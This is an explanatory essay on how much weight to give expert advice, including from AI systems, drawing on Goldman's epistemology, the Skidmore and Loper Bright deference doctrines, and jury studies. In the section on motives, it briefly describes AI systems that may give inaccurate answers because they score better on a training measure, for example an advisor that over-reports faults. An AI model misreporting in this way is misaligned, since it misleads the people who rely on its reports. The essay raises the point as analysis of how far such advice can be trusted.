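# How much weight to give expert advice from AI without being bound by it

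## What does it mean to give advice weight without being bound by it?

Giving advice persuasive weight means believing it as far as it deserves while remaining free to reject it. This matters most when an advisor, such as a doctor, a government agency or an AI system, makes a technical claim in a field it knows much better than the decision-maker, the person or body responsible for the decision. The decision-maker can't settle the matter by redoing the advisor's work, because it usually asked for advice for lack of the skill or time to do that work itself.

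AI systems now give a lot of this advice. At the end of 2026, the strongest often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. They still make mistakes, and methods for ensuring that they pursue their developers' intended aims remain imperfect.

Suppose a water utility runs a dam with a spillway gate that lets water out when the reservoir gets too high. The utility's board puts the chance that the gate is faulty at 5%. An AI advisor then reports that the gate is faulty, but nobody on the board can repeat the advisor's analysis. If the board acts on the report and it is wrong, the utility will pay for a needless repair, but if the board dismisses a correct report, the gate may jam in a flood.

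### Between ignoring and obeying

The board could ignore the report and stay at 5%, or it could obey and treat the fault as a settled fact. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes the corresponding errors of irrational scepticism, which discards better judgments in favour of worse ones, and blind deference, which lets hidden errors and biases through. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment in which accurate AI advice improved people's performance, while faulty advice left them less accurate than people who had no AI. Consulting the system also made participants more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

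People can come to obey AI advice without choosing to. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites a finding that fewer than 1% of searchers click through from Google's AI summaries to check them against their sources. This suggests that people rarely check a summary even when checking takes one click, though it doesn't prove misplaced trust, since most searches are trivial.

A board that gives the report persuasive weight moves away from 5%, by an amount that depends on what the advisor has done to deserve belief. It could become nearly certain that the gate is faulty and still be giving the report persuasive weight, as long as some finding, such as a clean inspection, would change its mind. American courts treat the views of expert agencies in roughly this way under the Skidmore doctrine, named after a 1944 Supreme Court case. According to the Federalist Society's summary,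 judges give an agency's reading of the law whatever weight it seems to warrant, without presuming it correct. Some philosophers think laypeople should defer more than this, and defend preemption, the view that a recognised authority's judgment should replace one's own reasons.

### Credit for the source and credit for the reasons

People can give advice two kinds of weight when deciding whether to believe it. Source weight depends on who or what gave the advice. Reason weight depends on the evidence and arguments for it, whoever offers them.

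The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gives a good example of source weight in *Experts*. A stranger in the street states a sophisticated mathematical proposition that you understand but have never thought about. Whether you should believe it depends a good deal on whether the stranger turns out to be a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old child. The proposition is the same in both cases, so only the source weight differs. If the child then writes out a proof and you can follow every line, you have reason weight, and the child's age no longer matters.

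The board can give the report either kind of weight. It gives source weight if it believes the report because the advisor was right about other gates. It gives reason weight if its members read a maintenance log the advisor points to and see that the gate took longer to open at each test. They would owe the same credit to a caretaker who had noticed the trend.

Arguments do not always produce reason weight, though. Goldman separates direct justification, where the listener can judge the premises and see that they support the conclusion, from indirect justification, where the listener only watches how the expert argues. A juror who sees one expert answer every objection while the rival answers none may infer that she knows more, and so have a reason to trust her, without being able to assess any of her answers. Goldman thinks this inference can be legitimate, but warns that quick, smooth replies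 are a poor guide to knowledge because coaching and practice also produce them. The warning applies with some force to AI systems, which produce fluent arguments for nearly anything.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a layperson can lack those reasons and still have good grounds for thinking that the expert has them. He considers a novice who hears two rival experts and has to decide which deserves more credence, and he lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use.

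**The experts' arguments.** Much of an expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot judge. Some statements are exoteric, meaning the novice can check them. The novice may also be unable to see how strongly the premises support the conclusion, so direct justification is hard to get.

**Agreement from other experts.** Numbers seem to help, but Goldman shows when they do not. Take a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Write H for the claim, X for the first expert's believing it and Y for the second's. The evidential force of an opinion is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the opinion is if H is true than if H is false. For two agreeing experts the ratio is

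$$\frac{P(X,Y \mid H)}{P(X,Y \mid \text{not-}H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X,H)}{P(Y \mid X,\text{not-}H)}$$

A blind follower agrees with the guru whether or not H is true, so the last fraction equals 1 and the follower's opinion adds no support. The same holds for a follower who agrees 80% of the time, if that rate is the same whether or not H is true. A second opinion adds support only if the person giving it is more likely to agree with the first expert when that expert is right than when that expert is wrong.

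**Appraisals by people who assess experts** include degrees, professional licences and ratings. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because established authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods and facts that the authorities themselves accept.

To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that runs through a whole field is harder for an outsider to spot.

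In Goldman's view, a person's track record may be a novice's best evidence of expertise, because novices can later check some claims that they can't assess when they are made. For example, a novice can't judge today whether the sun will be eclipsed over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there can see whether the prediction was right. A novice who sees someone repeatedly get such claims right can infer that the person is an expert without becoming one. But some novices can't get this evidence. A juror, for instance, has no way to collect the witnesses' past results.

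Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's kinds of evidence are the right ones to consider but denies that novices can use them when it matters. Climate sceptics, for example, often admit that most scientists disagree with them but attribute the consensus to groupthink. Only someone with expertise in the field knows how much its scientists properly rely on one another, which is what one needs to know to rule out groupthink. Track records have the same weakness. If brakes work well after a repair, a customer can tell that the mechanic knows how to fit brake pads, but not whether the old pads needed replacing. Levy concludes that people use Goldman's evidence to extend trust they already have to new sources, and that it does little to help someone who has no idea whom to trust.

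The mechanic example also applies to the dam, because a gate working after an expensive repair does not show that it was broken before. But Levy's pessimism best fits long-running public disputes, where skilled and sometimes dishonest people try to obscure the evidence. The board is in a better position because it has one advisor and a question with a physical answer, and it can find that answer, for instance by having someone examine the old parts.

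### Four criteria for an AI advisor

Most of Goldman's list reduces to four things that a decision-maker can ask about an advisor.

| Criterion | What the decision-maker asks | Goldman's nearest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Track record | How often have the advisor's past claims proved right? | Track record |
| Consistency | Does the advisor give the same answer at another time, or to the same question in other words? | Agreement, with the advisor's own answers standing in for other experts |
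| Disclosed reasoning | What evidence and arguments does the advisor offer? | Arguments |
| Checkability | How far can someone test the claim without relying on the advisor? | Outside appraisals, and the exoteric part of an argument |

The fit is loosest for consistency, since an advisor can be consistently wrong. Interests and biases have no row because they affect all four. Anyone with reason to suspect an advisor's motives also has reason to discount its explanations and rely more on outside checks. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, start from AI and arrive at a similar list. They want systems to demonstrate competence, make claims that others could prove wrong, and behave honestly, which includes being candid about the limits of what they know.

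Goldman had human experts in mind, and an AI advisor upsets several of the assumptions that make the evidence work.

Asking a thousand copies of one model about the gate is close to polling the guru's followers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models from different companies are also less independent than they seem. They compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

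Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that any claim that this agreement is excessive depends on the baseline one picks, since many models miss some questions simply because the questions are hard. The same caution applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 yes-or-no questions. Some of that correlation is to be expected, because an outcome that nobody could have foreseen pushes every forecaster's error the same way. The baseline matters less to the board than to researchers, because a second model's agreement is weak evidence if that model is likely to repeat the first one's mistake, whether the cause is shared training data or a hard question.

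Developers also replace their models every few months, so a track record may belong to a system that the board is no longer consulting. Human engineers change more slowly and seldom lose an old skill overnight. Marchal and colleagues propose that AI agents carry secure digital credentials that include, among other things, the version of the model that is running. A board could then at least check whether a track record belongs to the version it is consulting.

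AI can also be opaque. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes AI applications that compute so quickly and in such complex ways that no human can fully grasp how they reach their results. When a layperson trusts a human expert, at least somebody understands the reasoning, which may not be true of these applications. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, accordingly disputes that AI deserves the trust laypeople give to experts merely because both are opaque to them. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also suggest that a system might be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

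*Of Opaque Oracles* argues, more practically, that scientists may rely on an opaque AI system, such as the protein-shape predictor AlphaFold2, once competent researchers have established by testing that it is reliable in the context at hand. That seems right where the correct answers eventually become known, as they do with gates, but it helps less where they don't. Marchal and colleagues expect that if AI comes to outperform human knowledge in important areas, people will have to judge its claims less by whether they are accurate and more by whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent. Opacity then becomes a serious handicap, because it makes the reasoning hard for outsiders to see.

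The last difference concerns motives. An AI system's developer has commercial interests, and training shapes what the system does. Lange therefore gives AI too much credit when he suggests that it may have fewer conflicts of interest than a human expert because it works without social or economic pressures. He makes this point in setting out the case for full deference, which he goes on to reject. Marchal and colleagues describe current systems as pursuing accuracy largely as a means to something else, such as satisfying whatever measure their training rewards. If an inaccurate answer would score better on that measure, the system may give that answer. If training penalised the utility's advisor heavily for missed faults and hardly at all for false alarms, it might report almost every gate as faulty. Its report on this gate would then give the board little reason to move from 5%.

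## How do courts weigh expert views that they are free to reject?

American judges often have to interpret laws that a federal agency applies every day. The agency usually knows the industry better than the judge does and has its own opinion of what the law requires. For eighty years, judges have had guidance on how to learn from such an opinion while staying free to reject it.

### Waiting for the fire alarm

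The guidance comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Skidmore v. Swift & Co* (1944). Seven employees of a packing plant in Fort Worth, Texas, sued for about $77,000 in overtime, damages and lawyers' fees. Besides their day jobs, they had to spend three or four nights a week in or near the company's fire hall in case of an alarm. Alarms were rare, and the company paid the men a little extra for each one. The rest of the time they slept, played pool or dominoes, or listened to the radio. They claimed these nights were working time under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on wages and hours. The trial court disagreed, saying that such pleasurable pursuits are not work, and an appeals court upheld its decision.

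Congress had created an Administrator to enforce the Act, and he had published a bulletin on waiting time. He thought that whether waiting counted as work depended on how freely workers could use the time and how long they went without having to do anything. A telephone operator with a switchboard in her home, for example, might fairly go unpaid for the hours when she normally slept. In a brief to the Court, he applied the same test to the men in the fire hall. He argued that their sleeping and eating time should not count as work, but that the rest of their waiting should, because nothing suggested that they would have chosen to spend it there.

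The justices did not treat this view as binding. No statute required them to follow the Administrator, and he had not reached his view by hearing evidence from both sides. But he had more specialised experience and had investigated more widely than a judge is likely to. The Court therefore told judges to weigh his opinions by how thoroughly he had considered the question, whether his reasoning was valid, whether he had been consistent, and anything else that gave them "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

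The trial court had wrongly assumed that waiting could never be work, so the Court sent the case back for new findings without awarding the men any overtime. The Court did not say how much weight the Administrator's view of the fire hall deserved, so its opinion gives judges a list of factors but no example of how to apply them.

### What each factor is evidence of

Thoroughness is evidence that the agency has not overlooked anything important, and a judge can often recognize it without being an expert. *The Skidmore Compromise* (Zaic, 2026) describes a 2001 case about a customs ruling on sugar syrup, in which a federal appeals court gave the agency credit partly because it had invited comments from the sugar industry and answered the two main legal objections. This is source weight, since it depends on how the agency worked and not on whether the judge finds its answer convincing. Thoroughness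 is also fairly easy to fake. Padding a report used to take staff time, but an AI system can produce a hundred pages of apparent diligence in minutes.

The validity of the agency's reasoning is the only factor that plainly gives weight to reasons. According to Zaic, the legal scholar Tom Hickman objects that a court can't know whether an agency's reasons deserve respect until it has worked out what reasons would justify the decision, and by then it hardly needs the agency. The objection is right about a judge who can assess the whole argument. Many judges can't, but they can still spot a contradiction or a missing step in an argument they could not have constructed. For them, finding no such flaw is some evidence that the argument is sound.

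Consistency with earlier and later statements suggests that the agency did not invent its view to win the case at hand. It counts for more when the agency had a reason to change its mind, such as a new president with other priorities. If later officials merely copied the old position, their agreement adds as little as that of Goldman's guru-followers. Consistency also matters because people plan around what an agency has told them, whether or not the agency was right. An employer who followed the Administrator's bulletin could fairly have complained if a court had then made him pay damages for doing so.

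The last factor is open-ended. Judges have used it to give weight to an agency's expertise, the formality of the procedure behind a ruling, and how long the agency has held a view. Expertise makes an opinion more likely to be right, but only within the expert's subject. The Administrator knew how people in many trades spent their idle hours, which was directly relevant to the fire hall, but he had no similar advantage in reading the grammar of the Act.

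The Court did not rank the factors or explain how to combine them. Kristin Hickman and Matthew Krueger studied later cases and found that courts disagreed about which factor to apply first, how the factors relate and what each one means.

### Forty years of binding deference

In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) the Court gave agencies' views much more weight. The Environmental Protection Agency had allowed states to treat all the polluting equipment in a plant as though it sat under a single bubble, and the parties disagreed over whether this fitted the words "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The Court told judges to ask first whether Congress had settled the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if they would have read it differently. The agency had changed its interpretation from time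 to time, which would have counted against it under *Skidmore*, but the Court deferred to it anyway.

Zaic uses a multiple-choice maths question to explain the difference between epistemic and doctrinal deference. Your friend Martha thinks the answer is C. You show epistemic deference if you give her opinion some weight, and more if she is a state maths champion. Most lawyers understood Skidmore this way. Doctrinal deference means that you must write C even if you think the answer is something else. Chevron required this kind of deference, and within the limits of reasonableness it worked like preemption.

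The tax lawyer John Townsend, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Townsend on Loper Bright Flip Flops on Chevron Deference* (2026), argues that Chevron was weaker than this and only broke ties when a court could not tell which reading was best. That may describe how some judges used it, but the Court's 1984 wording also applied to judges who had their own view.

The two doctrines also have different justifications. Under Skidmore, a judge gives weight to an agency's view because it is likely to be right. The Court came to justify Chevron by presuming that when Congress left a statute ambiguous, it meant the agency to choose the interpretation. A water utility's board could likewise authorise software to open a spillway gate in a storm without believing that all its decisions will be correct.

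The U.S. Supreme Court overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a challenge to a rule that made fishing vessel owners pay for the monitors they had to carry. Six justices held that Chevron conflicted with the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". In their view, every statute has a single best meaning, and judges must use their own judgment to find it. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to do whatever is "appropriate", but courts no longer infer that discretion from ambiguity alone.

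The majority cited Skidmore with approval. The justices wrote that judges may still "seek aid" from an agency's interpretation, which may be especially useful if it dates from around the time Congress passed the law and has not changed since. They added that an agency's view may be "especially informative" where it rests on facts within its expertise. They didn't say whether a judge should give an agency's argument more weight than the same argument from anyone else.

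### Should it matter that the agency said it?

McGinnis and Pillari (2026), in *Against Deferential Skidmore*, distinguish two versions of the Skidmore doctrine. Under "educational Skidmore", a judge treats an agency's opinion like a learned treatise, which counts as far as its reasons and facts convince her. Under "deferential Skidmore", the opinion gets extra weight because an agency holds it. The first is close to reason weight, and the second is a kind of source weight. McGinnis and Pillari think only the first is lawful.

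They point out that the 1946 Act requires courts to defer to agencies on facts but contains no such requirement for questions of law. They also argue that Skidmore was at first narrower than a general rule about expertise. Neither the government nor the employees had asked for deference, the justices cited no authority for giving it, and the Court at first used the case almost entirely in wage disputes, where employers faced heavy penalties and needed to rely on official guidance. Finally, they argue that giving an agency's view extra weight is unfair when the government is a party to the case, as it often is.

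The argument that matters most outside the courtroom is that agencies don't need source weight because they can explain themselves. McGinnis and Pillari argue that an agency's experts have already had to persuade its political leaders, so they should be able to persuade a judge with the same explanation. This is fairly convincing when the dispute is about the meaning of a sentence, since interpreting text is a judge's job. It is weaker for technical questions, because the agency head may have accepted the staff's conclusion partly out of trust in them and not on the explanation alone.

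Their distinction between the two versions is also less sharp than it first looks. They accept that courts assess the credibility of expert witnesses, which is a quality of the witness rather than the argument. Their real objection is to giving an agency credit for its official status. A judge could agree and still give more weight to an agency whose factual claims had often proved right.

McGinnis and Pillari acknowledge that most scholars disagree with them. Jacobi and Mickel argue in *Skidmore in the Post-Loper Bright Era of Environmental Law* (2025) that Skidmore now has a central role when courts review how agencies read statutes. Daniel Farber, writing for the Center for Progressive Reform, reads Loper Bright as endorsing Skidmore. The best argument for giving expertise some weight of its own dates from at least 1979, when David Woodward and Ronald Levin wrote that running a programme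 day to day shows an agency the practical consequences of reading a statute one way or another. Much of that knowledge is hard to put into a brief, so a judge who credits only what she can verify on the page will miss some of it.

In a student note, Zaic proposes a compromise in which judges use every other tool of interpretation first. If two readings then seem equally plausible, the judge should side with the agency if its reasoning is valid and thorough and its view comes from experience. He leaves out consistency as a condition because courts' older rules already favour early and long-standing interpretations, and judges should apply those rules before deciding that the readings are tied.

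As a way of dividing power between courts and agencies, this is tidy. As a way of using evidence it is odd. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 45% chance that reading B is the best one and a 55% chance that reading A is. The agency favours B, and it is twice as likely to favour B if B is best than if A is. That is a likelihood ratio of 2, which should raise the judge's credence in B to

$$\frac{0.45 \times 2}{0.45 \times 2 + 0.55 \times 1} \approx 62\%$$

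Under the tiebreaker she has to ignore the agency and choose A. If she had started at exactly 50%, the same opinion would have settled the case.

Zaic would reply that an agency's opinion doesn't change what a statute means, just as his saying that the answer to an equation is twelve doesn't make it twelve. That is true, but the opinion can still be evidence of what the statute means, in the way that people can learn the temperature from a thermometer that doesn't affect it. His own example of Martha the maths champion supports this. A better defence of the tiebreaker is that agencies have a stake in their cases. If an agency would have argued for B whether or not B was best, its advice is not evidence for B, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge should stay at 45%.

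### How the appeals courts have divided

The regional federal appeals courts, called circuits, have taken several of these positions. In *Lopez v. Garland* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that courts may owe an agency anything from "great respect to near indifference". It respected the Board of Immigration Appeals' reading of a statute because the Board had been thorough and consistent and had relevant expertise. McGinnis and Pillari object that the judges never independently found that reading to be the best one. Some observers called the decision a revival of Chevron, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End*. In a 2025 dissent, Judge Bumatay of the same circuit wrote that once judges have found the plain meaning, they have no reason to check whether the executive branch agrees.

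In *Mayfield v. Department of Labor* (2024), the Fifth Circuit made the sceptical argument that an agency's reading doesn't need deference if it is the best one and doesn't deserve any if it isn't. This is a good objection to adopting a reading that a judge has already found to be inferior, but it doesn't apply to a judge who is still making up her mind, and she is the one who needs advice. The same reasoning would make second medical opinions pointless, because the first diagnosis is either right or wrong.

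Other circuits are closer to the Ninth than to the Fifth. The Fourth Circuit sent a case back in 2025 with instructions to consider how persuasive the Bureau of Prisons' interpretation was. Judge Nalbandian of the Sixth Circuit described Skidmore as a matter of "epistemic, rather than binding, authority", a good short definition of persuasive weight. Gluck found in *A year after Loper Bright* that judges on the Sixth and Eleventh Circuits were divided over whether Skidmore survives, while nearly every other circuit had invoked it favourably.

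The Supreme Court has been less direct. Gluck notes that the justices never used the word "Skidmore" in the year after Loper Bright. But in three cases, including one about gun-making kits, they interpreted a statute themselves and then remarked that the agency had long read it the same way. She calls this "Shadow Skidmore" and thinks it may fade as judges get used to deciding technical cases without help.

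The agency's view may have little effect on the decision when the justices use it like this. Agreement from an advisor should raise a judge's confidence only if disagreement would have lowered it. If the justices mention a long-standing agency view when it matches their own and pass over it when it doesn't, they are citing it to support a conclusion they reached without it. Three cases are too few to tell whether they do this.

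The Court has not yet settled the argument. In June 2026 it sent back a case that had asked whether courts may defer when an agency applies a statute to undisputed facts, after the government's own lawyer conceded an error, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports. In another case, about deference to the commission that writes the federal sentencing guidelines, Justice Gorsuch worried that a ruling for deference could blow a "pretty big hole" in the Court's recent decisions. His colleagues seemed less concerned, according to Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?*

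### Does the doctrine change who wins?

People disagree so much about how much weight courts should give agencies' views that one would expect the choice to affect case outcomes. Researchers have mostly looked for this effect by counting how often agencies win.

Hickman and Krueger read federal appeals court decisions that applied Skidmore after the Supreme Court revived it in 2001. They classed a court as using a sliding scale of deference if it discussed at least one of the Skidmore factors, and as using independent judgment if it simply decided which reading was right. Agencies won just over 60% of the cases. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker (2017) studied a larger set of over 1,500 agency interpretations that came before the appeals courts from 2003 to 2013. Agencies won 77.4% of the time under Chevron and 56% under Skidmore.

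Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, collected 91 lower-court decisions from the 14 months after Loper Bright overruled Chevron. They counted an agency win whenever the court agreed with the agency's reading, even if the court struck down the rule for another reason. They treated a court as applying Skidmore if it relied on any of the Skidmore factors, whether or not it named the case. The table sorts their results by how the court reached its decision.

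| How the court decided | Cases | Agency wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An earlier ruling under Chevron still applied | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading and used Skidmore factors | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| The court chose the best reading without Skidmore factors | 34 | 19 (56%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

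Comparing the fourth and fifth rows shows almost no difference. Goodwin and Holm conclude that the factors do not appreciably change results and that lawyers should not make them a priority. But one of these rows has only 15 cases, too few to support much of a conclusion either way. A 95% confidence interval for the agencies' win rate in that row runs from about 30% to 75%, so the factors might help agencies a good deal, hurt them or do nothing.

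More cases would not solve the deeper problem that judges choose whether to discuss the Skidmore factors, rather than being assigned to at random. Some may discuss them when they already agree with the agency and want more support, and others when the question is hard. Goodwin and Holm also found a few courts that used the factors against the agency, for example because it had departed from its past practice. Pooling these cases could hide real effects that point in opposite directions.

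Barnett and Walker's 21-point gap has a similar weakness. Courts generally reserved Chevron for interpretations that agencies had adopted through a formal procedure, and used Skidmore for less formal ones such as opinion letters. Courts may have upheld the formal interpretations more often simply because agencies had prepared them more carefully.

A steady government win rate does not show that Loper Bright changed nothing, because agencies can also adapt to the doctrine. Suppose an agency adopts bold readings under Chevron and wins 70% of its cases. After Chevron ends, its lawyers recommend more cautious readings, and it wins 70% again, although the doctrine has changed what it does. Challengers adapt as well, by suing over different rules. Either kind of adaptation could affect the figure in Miller & Chevalier's *Lisandra Ortiz Quoted on Skidmore Deference in Law360* (2026), which recounts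 a Justice Department report that the government has won about 60% of challenges since Loper Bright, much as before.

To isolate the effect of the agency's view, researchers would need to give the same cases to similar judges and show the view to only some of them. Even then, they would learn only how far the view moved the judges, not whether the judges were right to move, because there is no independent standard for checking what an ambiguous statute means.

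### Where the comparison with AI fails

Goldman thought a track record of correct answers might be a novice's best evidence. The Skidmore factors don't include one, because judges can see whether an agency has been consistent but can't find out how often its past readings were correct, except by asking whether other judges agreed. The board can check answers more directly, because an engineer can take a gate apart.

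Agencies also answer to the law and to voters in ways that an AI advisor does not. Congress can rewrite the statute, a new president can replace the agency's leaders, and the agency's lawyers will face the same judges again. These pressures give an agency some reason to be careful, though they also make its opinions more political. The company behind an AI advisor has customers and may face lawsuits, but nobody elected it, and the board probably can't question the people who trained the system. Changes in an AI advisor's answers are also harder to interpret. A judge can guess why an agency reversed itself after an election, but an update that changes an AI advisor's answer may have corrected a mistake or introduced one.

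The biggest difference is who knows more about the question. The U.S. Supreme Court justified its ruling in Loper Bright partly by saying that courts have special competence in resolving ambiguous statutes and agencies don't. A judge who rejects an agency's reading is therefore relying on her own training in interpreting statutes. The board has no comparable training to rely on when it rejects a report about a gate.

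American law gives agencies' views more than persuasive weight on questions of fact, where agencies often know more than judges. Under the 1946 Act, a court must accept an agency's factual findings from a formal proceeding if substantial evidence supports them, even if the judge would have found otherwise. To get this deference, the agency has to hold a hearing, let the other side challenge the evidence and keep a record that a court can inspect. The board's question is also factual, but its advisor has done none of these things, so its advice doesn't qualify for the same deference.

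## How well do judges and jurors assess expert testimony?

Trials challenge an expert's factual claims in a way that the utility's AI advisor has not faced. Each side can call experts and question the other side's, in front of a judge or jurors who usually know much less than the experts do. Hans (2025) recalls in *Juries Judging Science* that Learned Hand, later a famous federal judge, complained in 1901 that jurors need an expert because they lack his knowledge, yet have to decide whether he is right.

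American courts handle expert witnesses in two stages. A judge decides whether the testimony is reliable enough for the jury to hear. If it is, the jury (or the judge, if there is no jury) decides how much of it to believe, and is free to believe none of it.

### The judge as gatekeeper

The modern test for admitting expert testimony comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Published studies of patients had found no link, so the families' experts relied on animal tests, chemical comparisons and a reanalysis of the published data. The Supreme Court told federal judges to consider several factors, none of them decisive: whether the experts' theory was testable and had been tested, whether it had gone through peer review, how often the method gave wrong answers, and whether scientists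 in the field generally accepted it.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's screening duty to engineers and other experts who are not scientists. After a fatal blowout, a tyre expert had concluded that the tyre was defective, mainly by looking at it and feeling it. The Court accepted that tyre experts can learn things this way, but upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony because nobody had shown that the method could settle whether this particular tyre was defective. A water utility's board could similarly ask whether its AI advisor has a reliable way of diagnosing a particular gate, even though the advisor may be excellent at engineering in general.

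Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, expert testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal rules, explains that many courts had left these requirements for the jury to weigh. The 2023 amendment therefore states that the side offering an expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets them. This standard is still low, and an expert who meets it may deserve very little belief.

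Judges understand some of the Daubert factors much better than others. In a survey of 400 state trial judges by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001), most understood peer review and general acceptance, which depend on what other experts think. Only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of error rates or of falsifiability, the idea that evidence could prove a theory wrong. Those two factors require some grasp of the method itself.

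This is weaker evidence against judges than it seems, because a judge in a real case gets written arguments from both sides and doesn't have to explain scientific terms from memory. But judges have also done poorly in experiments that asked them to assess specific studies. Margaret Bull Kovera describes one in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. She and Bradley McAuliff had judges read about research that a psychologist wanted to present in a workplace case, and the quality of the research made little difference to whether judges would admit it. Kovera and Jacqueline Austin Chorn later tested judges, lawyers and mock jurors, and all three groups were largely insensitive to scientific quality, according to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*. If lawyers miss the flaws too, their written arguments won't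 alert the judge to them.

### Should experts teach the jury or tell it the answer?

In *The Common Law Theory of Experts*, Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller (1993) asked whether experts should educate jurors or jurors should defer to them. Education means explaining the subject well enough for jurors to reach their own conclusion, while deference means jurors accept the expert's conclusion. Allen and Miller preferred education because a trial is meant to produce a verdict from people who have understood the evidence, and when jurors defer, a witness does part of that job.

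Nobody can teach jurors toxicology in an afternoon, but they may not need to learn much of it. Hans cites the legal scholar Richard Lempert's account of a trade secrets trial in which the chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors. With one exception, their views of the case were still sensible, because a fair verdict didn't depend on understanding the chemistry as a scientist would.

A better objection is that education never removes deference entirely. A well-taught juror may see why tumours in exposed rats suggest that a chemical causes cancer, but she still has to trust that the rats had tumours. The useful question is which parts of an argument she can check and which she must accept from the witness. On that view, Allen and Miller's ideal is still worth pursuing, because each step the juror understands is one fewer that depends on the expert's honesty and skill.

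The philosopher and legal scholar Scott Brewer (1998) raised a harder problem in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process*. Suppose two qualified experts contradict each other, and a juror who can't follow the science believes the one with the better credentials. Both experts have credentials, and she would need to know something about the field to tell which credentials matter. Brewer argued that her choice is therefore arbitrary, so her belief isn't justified even if it is true. He thought the parties were owed a decision that wasn't arbitrary, and suggested that whoever decides such a case should have scientific training as well as legal authority.

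Goldman would answer that credentials, past results and signs of bias can each be evidence without being conclusive. That seems right when the experts differ clearly in these respects. When they don't, the law can rely on the burden of proof, which Brewer underrates. A juror who can't tell which expert is right can find that the plaintiff has not proved the case, and her own uncertainty justifies that finding.

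The board can't escape so easily, because leaving the gate alone is also a decision.

### When jurors can't follow the testimony

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested how people respond to science they can't follow. They showed 54 mock jurors from around Princeton a videotaped trial in which a worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. His expert was either a professor with degrees from prestigious universities and 45 articles on cancer, or one from lesser-known institutions with far fewer publications. The expert testified either in plain words, saying for example that PCBs caused "liver disease", or in jargon, saying they caused "hepatomegaly". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged the two versions equivalent in content. The company's expert always had strong credentials and used jargon.

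| Worker's expert | Mock jurors | Voted for the worker | Average estimate that PCBs caused his illness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong credentials, jargon | 12 | 91% | 96% |
| Modest credentials, jargon | 16 | 64% | 49% |
| Strong credentials, plain words | 14 | 64% | 53% |
| Modest credentials, plain words | 12 | 83% | 70% |

Credentials helped the expert only when he used jargon. The mock jurors seem to have judged the testimony itself when they could follow it and relied on his credentials when they couldn't.

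The votes are weaker evidence for this than the paper suggests. It reports the gap between 91% and 64% as highly significant, with a p-value of .001, but the groups were small, and the percentages correspond to roughly 11 out of 12 people and 10 out of 16. The same test on those counts gives a p-value of about .18. The probability estimates show a much clearer effect. Still, the participants heard no cross-examination and did not discuss the case with each other, both of which happen in real trials.

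It can be reasonable to give weight to credentials, but the 96% figure is odd. The company's expert was just as well qualified and said the opposite, so the credentials should have cancelled out and left people unsure, yet they ended up almost certain. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the credentials and the impressive language may have reinforced each other. If so, an AI advisor that writes like a specialist could gain unearned credibility with the people who understand it least.

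### Does an opposing expert help?

Courts rely on cross-examination and opposing experts to expose weak testimony. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) tested cross-examination on undergraduates acting as jurors in a hostile workplace case. Hans reports that cross-examination did not make them more sensitive to the quality of the expert's research.

In *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors* (2008), Levett and Kovera gave community members a written trial in which a defence expert relied on either good or poor research. Some participants read only that expert's testimony. Others also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version specifically criticised the first expert's methods. The opposing expert made people more sceptical of expert testimony in general, even when it relied on good research, and did not help them spot the flaws in the poor research.

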